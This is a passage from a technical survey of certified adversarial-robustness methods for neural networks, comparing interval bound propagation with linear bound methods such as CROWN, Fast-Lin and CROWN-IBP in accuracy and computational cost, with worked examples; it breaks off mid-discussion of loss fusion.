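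Linear bounds can be looser than intervals because they approximate the ReLU differently. If a neuron's value z before the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly the interval bound. The polytope's lower bound is the line z/2, which falls to −0.5. Linear bounds usually make up for this by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs, which lets opposing effects cancel. A network trained with interval bounds may have few opposing effects left to cancel. Mao and colleagues measure this with *propagation tightness*, the exact radius divided by the interval radius in a local linear approximation of the network. A value near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact for that approximation, and Mao and colleagues found much higher values in networks trained for larger perturbation radii.

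Training therefore changes the network so that interval bounds fit it more tightly. It is less clear why training on a tighter bound does not work even better, and researchers have offered several explanations.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds over-regularise the network, keeping its weights too small. They trained a small MNIST network on the polytope bound while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 it fell slightly as the verified error began to climb. When they trained with a hybrid of CROWN and interval bounds, the norm kept growing and the error did not rise much. This is a correlation in one small network, and the small weights could be a symptom of poor optimisation rather than its cause.

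A second explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) attributes this argument to Jovanović and colleagues. For example, CROWN gives the lower line of an unstable neuron slope 1 if u is larger than −l, and slope 0 otherwise. If l = −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest point of the line jumps from 0 to −1, so a tiny change in the weights can cause a sudden change in the bound. Interval limits vary continuously with the weights because they involve only sums, products, absolute values and maxima.

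Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), emphasise smoothness, meaning how steadily the loss and its gradient change from one training step to the next. They treat IBP as a linear relaxation whose lines all have slope zero, and prove an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change between two settings of the weights. Two of the limit's three terms depend on the slope of the final linear bound with respect to the input, and both are zero for IBP. Because this is only an upper limit, and the third term may differ between methods, the theorem does not prove that IBP always has the smoother loss.

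Their experiments support the idea, though. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP started with a loss of 1.64 and the polytope method with 0.85, as expected from its tighter bound. By the end, IBP had the lower error, 73.19% against 73.91%, and its loss had varied much less along the gradient direction. They then designed a method with tight bounds and a smoother loss, which reduced the error to 70.92%. That result is stronger evidence than the 0.7-point gap between IBP and the polytope method, although the new method changed the bounds as well as the smoothness.

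Discontinuity is an extreme form of non-smoothness, so the two explanations overlap, and both could contribute to the stalled weights that Zhang and colleagues observed. Neither explanation makes looseness an advantage in itself. Lee and colleagues note that the polytope method tends to do best at small radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Interval bounds can also over-regularise networks. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, close to zero.

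### What interval-certified networks can represent

Training has to arrange a network so that intervals fit it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites two theoretical results on whether such an arrangement always exists, and they seem at first to conflict.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired and has interval bounds on any box that are close to the function's true range there. Networks that intervals can certify can therefore still approximate every such function. The theorem shows that these networks exist, but not that a practical size is enough or that gradient descent would find them.

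Mirman and colleagues later proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some true statement about the network's behaviour around those points. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Some sets of points lie far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but interval analysis cannot prove that any network with one hidden layer is robust at every point in the set.

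The two results are compatible because Baader and colleagues choose a network to suit a given function and error tolerance, while Mirman and colleagues take the network as given and choose a true statement about it that interval analysis cannot prove. Neither result predicts how much accuracy interval training will lose on photographs.

### Combining attacks with intervals

Most recent methods reduce the influence of intervals by adding an attack. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point and then propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack's loss and the interval loss. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

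The best settings depend strongly on the radius. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the interval loss in MTL-IBP had a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's boxes had 10% of the full training radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255.

The newest methods also use distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an existing one, called the teacher, in this case a PGD-trained network that is accurate but hard to certify. De Palma trains the new network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on unaltered ones, and adds the interval loss.

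The table compares certified accuracy, in per cent, for plain IBP, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the first two methods with an automated search. All the networks have seven layers, and complete verifiers produced all the figures.

| Dataset and radius | IBP (Mao and colleagues) | IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | AD-CERT |
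|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 | 94.00 | 93.90 | 93.73 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 55.99 | 64.41 | 64.54 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 35.35 | 35.41 | 35.27 | 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 | 21.60 | 27.73 | 30.67 | 28.19 |

Adding an attack gains about nine points at the small radii, but almost nothing at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above half a point as significant, and by that standard AD-CERT is roughly level with plain IBP at 8/255. Its 35.84% is less than one point above Shi and colleagues' 2021 result. SortNet, which uses a special architecture instead of ReLUs, reaches 40.39%.

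Accuracy on unaltered images is still low at this radius. AD-CERT classifies 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 78.71% for a PGD-trained network and 91.27% for ordinary training. The published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

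Mao and colleagues also estimate how much computation these methods need. With M attack steps in total across restarts, SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times as much computation as ordinary training. For MTL-IBP, M + 2 seems one too low, since the method also needs the loss at the attacked point. AD-CERT adds a forward pass through the teacher. TAPS attacks every class separately, so most of its computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, K.

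MTL-IBP is relatively fast to train in practice because it often works best with single-step attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours with IBP, 6 with MTL-IBP, 11 with SABR and 18 with PGD, all on the same type of graphics processor.

Verification can take far more computation than training. Mao and colleagues compared what different certifiers could prove about the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The last two columns give the percentages of images that a complete verifier certified and that withstood attack.

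| Training method | Intervals | CROWN with interval bounds | Complete verifier | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Two forward passes per image certify almost all the images that a complete verifier can for the IBP-trained network, but almost none for the MTL-IBP network, whose extra eight points of certified accuracy therefore depend on the slower verifier. That verifier can finish on most images because at most 3.42% of the neurons are unstable, according to the interval bounds. Certifying the test set still took about 75 hours, compared with 10 hours for training.

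Much of that time may be unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best configurations. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They argue that researchers should now aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of continuing to raise time limits to certify a few more images.

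## Linear bounds and their cubic cost in width

Unlike interval propagation, linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons and finally of the input, so the effects of one pixel through different neurons can cancel. For the example network, this takes about as much computation as 4,000 forward passes, compared with two for intervals.

### Two lines around a ReLU

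Only unstable neurons need approximating. If the value z before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the ReLU is convex, this line is the lowest linear upper bound at every point between l and u.

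The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice. With α = 0 the line is exact for negative z and too low for positive z, and with α = 1 it is the other way round. One way to choose is to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU, which is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\alpha\, l^2 + (1-\alpha)\,u^2\bigr).$$

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if u is smaller. For l = −1 and u = 2, a slope of 1 leaves an area of 0.5 and a slope of 0 leaves 2. A slope of 2/3, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, leaves an area of 1.

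Both lines depend on l and u, so a certifier needs intermediate bounds for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Nearly all the computation goes into these intermediate bounds.

### Substituting backward to the input

Suppose the certifier already has the intermediate bounds and wants a lower bound on one margin. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, with a row of coefficients w. The certifier then works backward:

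1. Replace each neuron's output by its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. Either replacement can only lower the total. The result is a linear function of the layer's values before the ReLU.
2. Replace those values by the weights and biases applied to the previous layer's outputs. This step is exact. Collect the coefficients of each output.
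3. Repeat both steps for each earlier layer until only the input x′ remains.

Let D⁽ˡ⁾ be the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the chosen lines in layer l, and let β collect all the constants. Then

$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; a\,x' + \beta, \qquad a = w\,D^{(L-1)}W^{(L-1)}D^{(L-2)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which gives the certified bound

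$$\underline{m}_j = a\,x + \beta - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this formula for other norms in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance, for instance, the Euclidean length of *a* replaces the sum of absolute values.

The product for a has the same form as the gradient that PGD computes, except that the diagonal entries can be any slope from 0 to 1 and the resulting inequality holds throughout S. Bounding one margin therefore also takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and bounding the nine margins of the example network takes about as much as nine forward passes.

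### Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the Wong–Kolter bound

All four methods use the same upper line and the same backward substitution. On ReLU networks they differ only in the slope of the lower line, which divides them into two pairs.

Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues, 2018) makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). Wong and Kolter derived the same bound by relaxing verification to a linear program and using its dual, a second optimisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound for the first. Evaluating one well-chosen solution takes only a backward pass. Liu and colleagues note that the two algorithms are the same on ReLU networks.

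CROWN, from Zhang and Weng's team, uses the area rule to choose a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to ReLUs, so in exact arithmetic the two methods give the same bounds on ReLU networks, except perhaps when u = |l|, where both slopes leave the same area. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CROWN and DeepPoly as the tightest of the efficient methods that relax one neuron at a time.

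The CROWN paper compares CROWN with Fast-Lin by certified radius, the largest ε at which a method can prove robustness. The table gives averages over 100 images for the ℓ∞ ball, with one randomly chosen rival class per image. The times are for a single processor thread.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time (seconds) | CROWN time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.53 | 3.57 |
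| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 8.98 | 16.66 |

CROWN's radii are 21% and 26% larger, though still far below the usual test radii of 0.1 and 2/255. Zhang and colleagues say that CROWN takes less than twice as long, but on the MNIST network it took 2.3 times as long. One would expect a factor of about two, because CROWN computes separate sets of coefficients for a neuron's upper and lower bounds, while with parallel lines the two bounds share one set.

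The area rule is only a heuristic. Take ReLU(x) − 2x/3 for x between −1 and 2, which a small network can compute by passing x through a second neuron that is always active. Its minimum is 0. Fast-Lin's lower line for the ReLU is 2x/3, so the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0. CROWN's lower line is x, which leaves x/3 and gives a worse bound of −1/3, even though the area between the ReLU and this line is half as large.

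Neither parallel lines nor adaptive slopes remove most of the looseness, even on tiny networks. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) tested both on a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, small enough for an exact solver. On average, parallel lines certified a radius of 0.0365 and adaptive slopes 0.0371, while the true limit was 0.0830.

CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Where the function curves in only one direction between l and u, one bounding line joins the two endpoints and the other is a tangent. Where it curves in both directions, the algorithm finds suitable tangents by binary search. In the experiments, this added about 20% to the running time.

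### Where the cubic term comes from

To bound a hidden neuron in layer m, the certifier treats it as if it were the output and substitutes backward through the layers below it. It has to do this for every hidden neuron. With d = n, the count builds up as follows:

- Taking one neuron's coefficients back through one weight matrix costs n² multiply-adds.
- Doing the same for all n neurons in a layer multiplies an n × n matrix by another, which costs n³.
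- A neuron in layer m starts with its own row of weights and has m − 1 further matrices below it, so the whole layer costs (m − 1)n³.

Adding up the L − 1 hidden layers gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{L-1} (m-1)\,n^3 \;=\; \frac{(L-1)(L-2)}{2}\,n^3 \;=\; O(L^2n^3).$$

One factor of L comes from the number of layers that need bounds and the other from the length of each backward pass. Two factors of n come from the size of a weight matrix and the third from the number of neurons in a layer.

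For the example network the sum is 0 + 1 + … + 8 = 36, so computing the intermediate bounds on one side takes 36n³, or 36 billion, multiply-adds, about as many as 4,000 forward passes. Fast-Lin uses the same coefficients for both sides, so it gets the other side with almost no extra computation. CROWN needs the equivalent of about 8,000 forward passes for both.

In their later paper on certified training, Zhang and colleagues estimate the overhead at Ln times a forward pass, which would be 10,000 here. Xu and colleagues estimate one full pass per neuron, or 9,000. Both estimates have the correct order of growth, but they overstate the one-sided count because neurons in early layers have few matrices below them, and the average hidden neuron in this network has only four.

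| Network | One forward pass (multiply-adds) | Intermediate bounds, one side (multiply-adds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,000, depth 10 | 9.01 million | 36 billion | 4,000 |
| Width 2,000, depth 10 | 36.02 million | 288 billion | 8,000 |
| Width 1,000, depth 20 | 19.01 million | 171 billion | 9,000 |

In the second row, the input dimension doubles along with the width. Computing the bounds takes eight times as much computation when the width doubles, and almost five times as much when the depth doubles. In both cases, the ratio of this computation to that of a forward pass roughly doubles.

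When d differs from n, only the last product in each backward pass changes, because only the first weight matrix touches the input. The count becomes

$$\frac{(L-2)(L-3)}{2}\,n^3 + (L-2)\,n^2d.$$

Increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image raises the example network's total from 36 billion to about 53 billion. For a network with a single hidden layer, L = 2 and both terms are zero. The first layer's bounds come directly from its weights, so only the margins need backward passes. Results on such networks, like the one-layer MNIST networks that Liu and colleagues tested, therefore provide no evidence about the cubic growth in computation.

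Each layer needs its own pass, even though the pass for layer 9 goes through the same matrices as the pass for layer 8. In CROWN, the bound on each neuron uses the upper or lower line of an earlier neuron depending on the sign of a coefficient, and these signs differ from neuron to neuron, so the products differ too. Fast-Lin's lines are parallel, so their slopes do not depend on the sign, and one more product extends the coefficients of x from layer 8 to layer 9. But the constant β still depends on the signs of the coefficients at every layer in between, and finding those takes all the other products.

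### Searching for the largest radius

The count above is for one value of ε. Finding the largest certifiable radius means repeating the computation with different values, because changing ε changes the intermediate bounds and therefore the lines. Fast-Lin and CROWN use a binary search. Liu and colleagues needed 12 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 for the precision they chose. Twelve steps on the example network would take about 48,000 forward passes with Fast-Lin.

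They shortened the search by making use of failed proofs. Suppose that at some trial radius the bound on a margin is negative, but ax + β, its value at the unaltered image, is positive. The linear function is still a valid lower bound everywhere in the ball, and it stays positive for any change smaller than

$$\frac{a\,x+\beta}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

The smallest of these distances over all rival classes, or the trial radius if that is smaller, is a certified radius. In an ordinary binary search, a failed trial shows only that the radius was too large, but here it also gives a smaller radius that is safe. The modified search took between 7.68 and 10.77 steps on average for the one-layer MNIST networks, depending on how they had been trained, and between 8.05 and 9.33 on CIFAR-10. It saves steps, but the computation still grows with width and depth at the same rate.

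### Carrying the coefficients forward

The same lines can also move through the network from input to output. In what Xu and colleagues call forward mode, the certifier stores two linear functions of the input for every neuron, one below its value and one above. For the first layer, the coefficients are simply the weights W⁽¹⁾, an n × d matrix. Each later layer multiplies an n × n weight matrix by an n × d coefficient matrix, at a cost of n²d. The total is

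$$(L-2)\,n^2d + nKd \;=\; d\,\bigl[(L-2)\,n^2 + nK\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the computation for a forward pass without its first layer, so forward mode takes a little less computation than d forward passes. For the example network, this is 8.01 billion multiply-adds, or about 890 forward passes. The intermediate bounds need no separate passes, because each layer's linear functions give the range of its neurons.

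A count of 890 forward passes assumes one coefficient matrix per layer. Liu and colleagues need only one because their variant, which has complexity O(Ln²d), uses parallel upper and lower lines. It multiplies the slopes through the network exactly as Fast-Lin does but carries the constants forward by the interval rule. This avoids computing the coefficients at every intermediate layer, but it adds up errors that backward substitution would partly cancel. If the upper and lower lines have different slopes, forward mode needs two coefficient matrices per layer and about 1,780 forward passes.

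The proportion of work that forward mode saves shrinks as the input dimension grows. On the one-sided count, backward substitution takes (L − 2)(L − 3)/2 times n³ more multiply-adds than forward mode, which is 28 billion for the example network. It therefore takes 4.5 times as many as forward mode with 1,000 inputs, and about twice as many with 3,072. With the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, both methods take about 1.2 trillion multiply-adds, and forward mode saves only about 2%. Both have to compute a coefficient for every input in every hidden neuron, which is most of the computation when the input is much larger than the layers.

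Liu and colleagues assume that the width is usually much larger than the input dimension. In their own convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the hidden layers have 8,192, 1,024 and 100 neurons, so only the first is larger than the input.

Forward mode is most efficient when few inputs can change. Xu and colleagues point out that it needs coefficients only for the perturbed inputs and can treat the rest as constants. If an attacker could alter only a 25-pixel patch of a greyscale image, forward mode would take about 22 forward passes on the example network. They also suggest it for generative models, whose outputs can have more dimensions than the perturbed part of the input.

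The drawback of forward mode is looser bounds. It fixes an upper and a lower function for each neuron before it reaches the layers that use that neuron, whereas backward substitution combines all the ways a neuron affects the output before choosing a line.

Xu and colleagues compared the two on a Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences. The network was trained in the ordinary way and classified 82.5% of unaltered sentences correctly. The attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms, which left few enough combinations to try them all. This exhaustive check showed that 41.2% of sentences were classified correctly under every allowed replacement. Intervals certified 0.8% of sentences, forward mode certified 37.1%, and forward mode for the hidden values followed by one backward pass from the output certified 40.8%. On this task, linear bounds gave most of their benefit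 without separate backward passes for hidden neurons, though changing a few words is very different from changing every pixel of an image.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An appendix by Xu and colleagues works through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. There are no biases. Writing h for the value of a neuron after the ReLU and z for the value before it,

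$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 2x_1 + x_2, & z_2 &= -3x_1 + 4x_2,\\ z_3 &= 4h_1 - 2h_2, & z_4 &= 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad f = -2h_3 + h_4. \end{aligned}$$

The unaltered input is (0, 1) and ε is 2, so x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 3. In the first layer, z₁ then lies between −5 and 7 and z₂ between −10 and 18. These limits are exact, and all the methods start from them. The lower line of every unstable neuron has slope 0.

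Interval bounds put h₁ between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 18 after the ReLU. This puts z₃ between −36 and 28 and z₄ between 0 and 32. The output therefore lies between −2 × 28 + 0 = −56 and 32.

**Forward mode.** The upper lines for the first layer are

$$h_1 \le \tfrac{7}{12}(z_1+5) = 1.17x_1 + 0.58x_2 + 2.92, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac{18}{28}(z_2+10) = -1.93x_1 + 2.57x_2 + 6.43.$$

Adding twice the first bound to the second gives z₄ ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26. The terms in x₁ largely cancel, and the maximum is 24.29 instead of 32. Because z₄ is never negative, the fourth neuron is stable. The third neuron's lower line is zero, so 24.29 is also the upper bound on the output.

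For the lower bound, z₃ still lies between −36 and 28, so h₃ ≤ 0.4375z₃ + 15.75. Forward mode has already replaced z₃ by its upper function, 4.67x₁ + 2.33x₂ + 11.67, and z₄ by its lower function, which is zero. The result is

$$f \;\ge\; -4.08x_1 - 2.04x_2 - 41.71.$$

The terms in x₁ and x₂ can lower the result below the constant −41.71. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 they contribute −8.17 and −6.12, which gives a lower bound of −56. Forward mode's lower bound is therefore no tighter than the one from intervals.

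**Backward mode.** Starting from the output, the same upper line for h₃ gives f ≥ −0.875z₃ + z₄ − 31.5. Now substitute the exact formulas for z₃ and z₄:

$$f \;\ge\; -0.875(4h_1 - 2h_2) + 2h_1 + h_2 - 31.5 \;=\; -1.5h_1 + 2.75h_2 - 31.5.$$

The first neuron affects the output in two ways, with coefficients −3.5 and +2, which mostly cancel before the certifier picks a line for the neuron. Using the upper line for h₁ and zero for h₂ gives f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875, whose minimum is −42. The upper bound stays at 24.29.

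The network is simple enough that we can find its true range, −33 to 18.86. The table adds the results of the Fast-Lin and CROWN slopes and repeats everything for a radius of 0.5.

| Method | Output range at ε = 2 | Output range at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 to 32 | −17.5 to 12.5 |
| Forward mode, lower slope 0 | −56 to 24.29 | −10.83 to 9.5 |
| Backward mode, lower slope 0 | −42 to 24.29 | −7.5 to 9.5 |
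| Backward mode, Fast-Lin slopes | −60.60 to 52.61 | −7.5 to 16.29 |
| Backward mode, CROWN slopes | −78 to 24.29 | −7.5 to 9.5 |
| Exact | −33 to 18.86 | −6.5 to 9.43 |

At the larger radius, CROWN's lower bound is worse than the interval bound. The area rule gives both first-layer neurons a lower line of slope 1 because their upper bounds, 7 and 18, are larger in magnitude than their lower bounds, −5 and −10. These lines fall to −5 and −10, although a ReLU's output is never negative, and they also make the fourth neuron look unstable. A slope of 0 avoids the problem because each neuron's lower and upper lines then stay between 0 and its upper bound u. Xu and colleagues note that bounds with this slope are provably at least as tight as intervals.

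At the smaller radius, only one neuron in each hidden layer is unstable. The choice of slope no longer affects the lower bound, and the backward-mode bound is within 1 of the true minimum, while the interval bound is off by 11. The extra computation therefore helps much more when most neurons are stable.

### Convolutional networks

The cubic count treats every layer as a full matrix. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small patch of the layer before, and a certifier can exploit this. Consider L convolutional layers, each with c filters of k × k weights that move one pixel at a time, applied to an r × r image. Boopathy and colleagues give the cost of their method, CNN-Cert, and the cost of certifying the equivalent fully connected network as

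$$\text{CNN-Cert: } O(r^2L^6k^4c^3), \qquad \text{fully connected: } O(r^6L^2c^3).$$

The fully connected formula is L²n³ with a width of n = r²c. In the convolutional case, once the backward pass has gone j layers below a neuron, that neuron's coefficients cover a patch about jk pixels wide, so there are about j²k²c of them. Propagating each one back through another layer takes k²c multiply-adds. Multiplying by the r²c neurons in a layer gives r²j²k⁴c³, and summing over all pairs of layers gives about r²L⁴k⁴c³/12. This count grows with the fourth power of depth, so the published sixth power is a valid but probably loose upper limit.

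Dividing the two published formulas shows that the fully connected computation is larger by a factor of (r/Lk)⁴, where r is the width of the image and Lk is roughly the width of the region that affects one neuron in the last layer. The method's advantage therefore shrinks quickly with depth and disappears once Lk reaches r. With 3 × 3 filters, the factor is about 30 for a four-layer network on MNIST images and about 5 for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10.

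In the ℓ∞ experiments, CNN-Cert was 3.9 times as fast as Fast-Lin on a four-layer MNIST network with 5 filters per layer, 10 times as fast with 20 filters per layer, and 5.2 times as fast on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The formulas predict the CIFAR-10 speedup well but overstate the MNIST speedups, and they do not account for the effect of the number of filters. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which skip the zeros. CNN-Cert was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as this version on the same three networks, so most of its gain over the original Fast-Lin comes from avoiding multiplication by zero.

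By Boopathy and colleagues' formula, CNN-Cert takes L⁵k²c times as much computation as a forward pass. They describe the two as similar, which is true only in the sense that both run in polynomial time, unlike exact solvers. On a seven-layer network for Tiny-ImageNet, CNN-Cert took an average of 5,492 seconds (about an hour and a half) and certified an average radius of 0.0003, less than a tenth of the usual 1/255.

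## Ways to make linear bounds cheaper

CROWN needs roughly 8,000 forward passes for the example network, and all but about nine go into the intermediate bounds. Most shortcuts therefore compute these bounds less precisely but still run the backward pass from the output.

### Interval bounds for the hidden layers

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes every intermediate bound from interval propagation. It uses these bounds to set the two lines that bound each unstable ReLU, then substitutes backward once, from the margins to the input.

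For the example network, the interval pass takes 18 million multiply-adds. The backward pass multiplies nine rows of coefficients by nine matrices of a million weights each, which takes 81 million. The total of 99 million equals 11 forward passes, or 12 if the program includes an all-zero row for the correct class. In general, the two passes take O(KLn²) operations, compared with O(L²n³) for CROWN. One factor of L disappears because only the output layer needs a backward pass, and K replaces one factor of n because that layer has about K rows instead of n.

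Memory use also shrinks, since each table of coefficients has nine rows instead of 1,000. Convolutional layers are easier to handle too, because CROWN-IBP never multiplies one by another. It starts from the last layer, a small full matrix, and propagates its rows backward with transposed convolutions, which existing software runs efficiently.

An extension of the earlier example shows what this gives up. Two hidden neurons both equal x, for x between 0 and 1. A neuron in the next layer computes their difference, z, which is always 0, so the output, ReLU(z), is also 0.

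- Interval propagation puts z between −1 and 1, so its upper bound on the output is 1.
- CROWN-IBP uses the same limits for z, which give the upper line (z + 1)/2. Substituting backward then shows that z = x − x = 0, so the bound is 1/2.
- Full substitution finds that z = 0 before it draws any line, so the bound is exactly 0.

The final backward pass lets the two effects of x cancel, but it cannot remove the error in the line. This error grows with depth if the intervals widen from layer to layer, so CROWN-IBP works best on networks whose training keeps intervals narrow.

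### Two published costs for the same method

Liu and colleagues list the time complexity of CROWN-IBP as O(Ln³), while Zhang and colleagues give O(KLn²). Counting the matrix products shows that the second is correct. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies a matrix with K rows and n columns by an n × n weight matrix, which takes Kn² multiply-adds. Over L layers, this comes to KLn².

Bounding a hidden layer with n neurons takes on the order of Ln³ operations. Liu and colleagues use the same formula for the last layer in CROWN-IBP, reasoning that CROWN-IBP bounds it in the same way as CROWN, but the last layer has only K outputs. The two formulas agree when K is comparable to n, whereas Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that n is much larger than K. Their formula is still a valid upper limit, since big-O notation allows overestimates. For the example network, it gives 10 billion multiply-adds,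 about 100 times the actual number.

The difference reverses one of their comparisons. They state that their faster method, which carries linear functions forward in O(Ln²d) time, has lower complexity than CROWN-IBP because the input dimension d is smaller than n. But d should be compared with K, the number of classes. With 1,000 inputs and ten classes, their method takes about 890 forward passes and CROWN-IBP takes 11. In the two datasets they used, the input dimension is 78 times the number of classes for MNIST and 307 times for CIFAR-10.

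### Training with CROWN-IBP

At the start of training, interval bounds are so loose that the certified loss gives the optimiser little useful guidance. Zhang and colleagues therefore train on a weighted average of two lower bounds for each margin:

$$\underline{m}_j = (1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_j^{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_j^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most experiments, β, the weight on the linear bound, falls from 1 to 0 while the radius ε rises to its final value, so training ends on interval bounds alone. By then the network has adapted, and the two bounds are nearly equal. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where linear bounds work relatively well, β stays at 1 throughout.

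The table gives their 2019 results for their largest network. The last column gives the error of the CROWN-IBP network under a 200-step PGD attack. The IBP column gives the best result from three loss settings they ran.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47 | 7.02 | 6.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19 | 46.03 | 40.28 |
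| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81 | 66.94 | 65.42 |

At a radius of 8/255, the true robust error of the CROWN-IBP network lies within a range of 1.5 points, so a more precise certifier could certify at most 1.5 points more of the images. The network's main weakness is that it misclassifies 54.02% of unaltered images. These were the best published results of their time, but better-tuned interval training has since certified about 35% of images at this radius, compared with 33% for the CROWN-IBP network.

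Training was also more reliable with CROWN-IBP than with IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with each method, using the same loss weights. The worst verified error was 97.93% with IBP and 76.66% with CROWN-IBP.

At small radii, the problem was overfitting. One MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. Penalizing large weights reduced the test figure to 3.60%. This fits the paper's conjecture that training on linear bounds throughout keeps weights small, which would help at small radii and hurt at large ones.

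The counted computation for a CROWN-IBP bound is 5.5 times that for an interval bound, but training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. Zhang and colleagues explain that they usually compute the linear bound only while ε is rising, and that the method makes better use of the graphics processor.

### Fusing the loss with the network

The factor K has little effect on the amount of computation with ten classes but dominates it with 1,000. If the example network had 1,000 outputs, a forward pass would take 10 million multiply-adds. CROWN-IBP would carry 999 rows through the nine earlier matrices, which would take about 9 billion multiply-adds, or 900 forward passes. In this case K equals n, and the formula of Liu and colleagues is accurate.

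Training needs only one number per image, the loss. *Loss fusion*, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, bounds this number directly by treating the loss as the last layer of the network. The cross-entropy loss is log S, where

$$S = 1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{-m_j}.$$

Suppose interval propagation has put each margin between l_j and u_j. The exponential function is convex, so the straight line between its two endpoints lies above it:

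$$e^{-m_j} \;\le\; e^{-l_j} - s_j\,(m_j - l_j), \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{-l_j}-e^{-u_j}}{u_j-l_j}.$$

These lines add up to a constant minus the weighted sum Σ s_j m_j. That sum is one linear function of the last hidden layer, so the certifier can combine the 999 rows into one before it substitutes backward. Combining them takes a million multiply-adds and the rest of the backward pass takes 9 million, which together equal the compute of one forward pass instead of about 900. With the interval pass, the whole bound takes about three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

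Loss fusion can also make the bound tighter. Take two rival classes with margins 1 + x and 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each margin has a minimum of 0, so bounding them separately gives a loss of log 3, or 1.10. But the two margins always add up to 2, and they cannot both be 0. The fused bound uses this fact:

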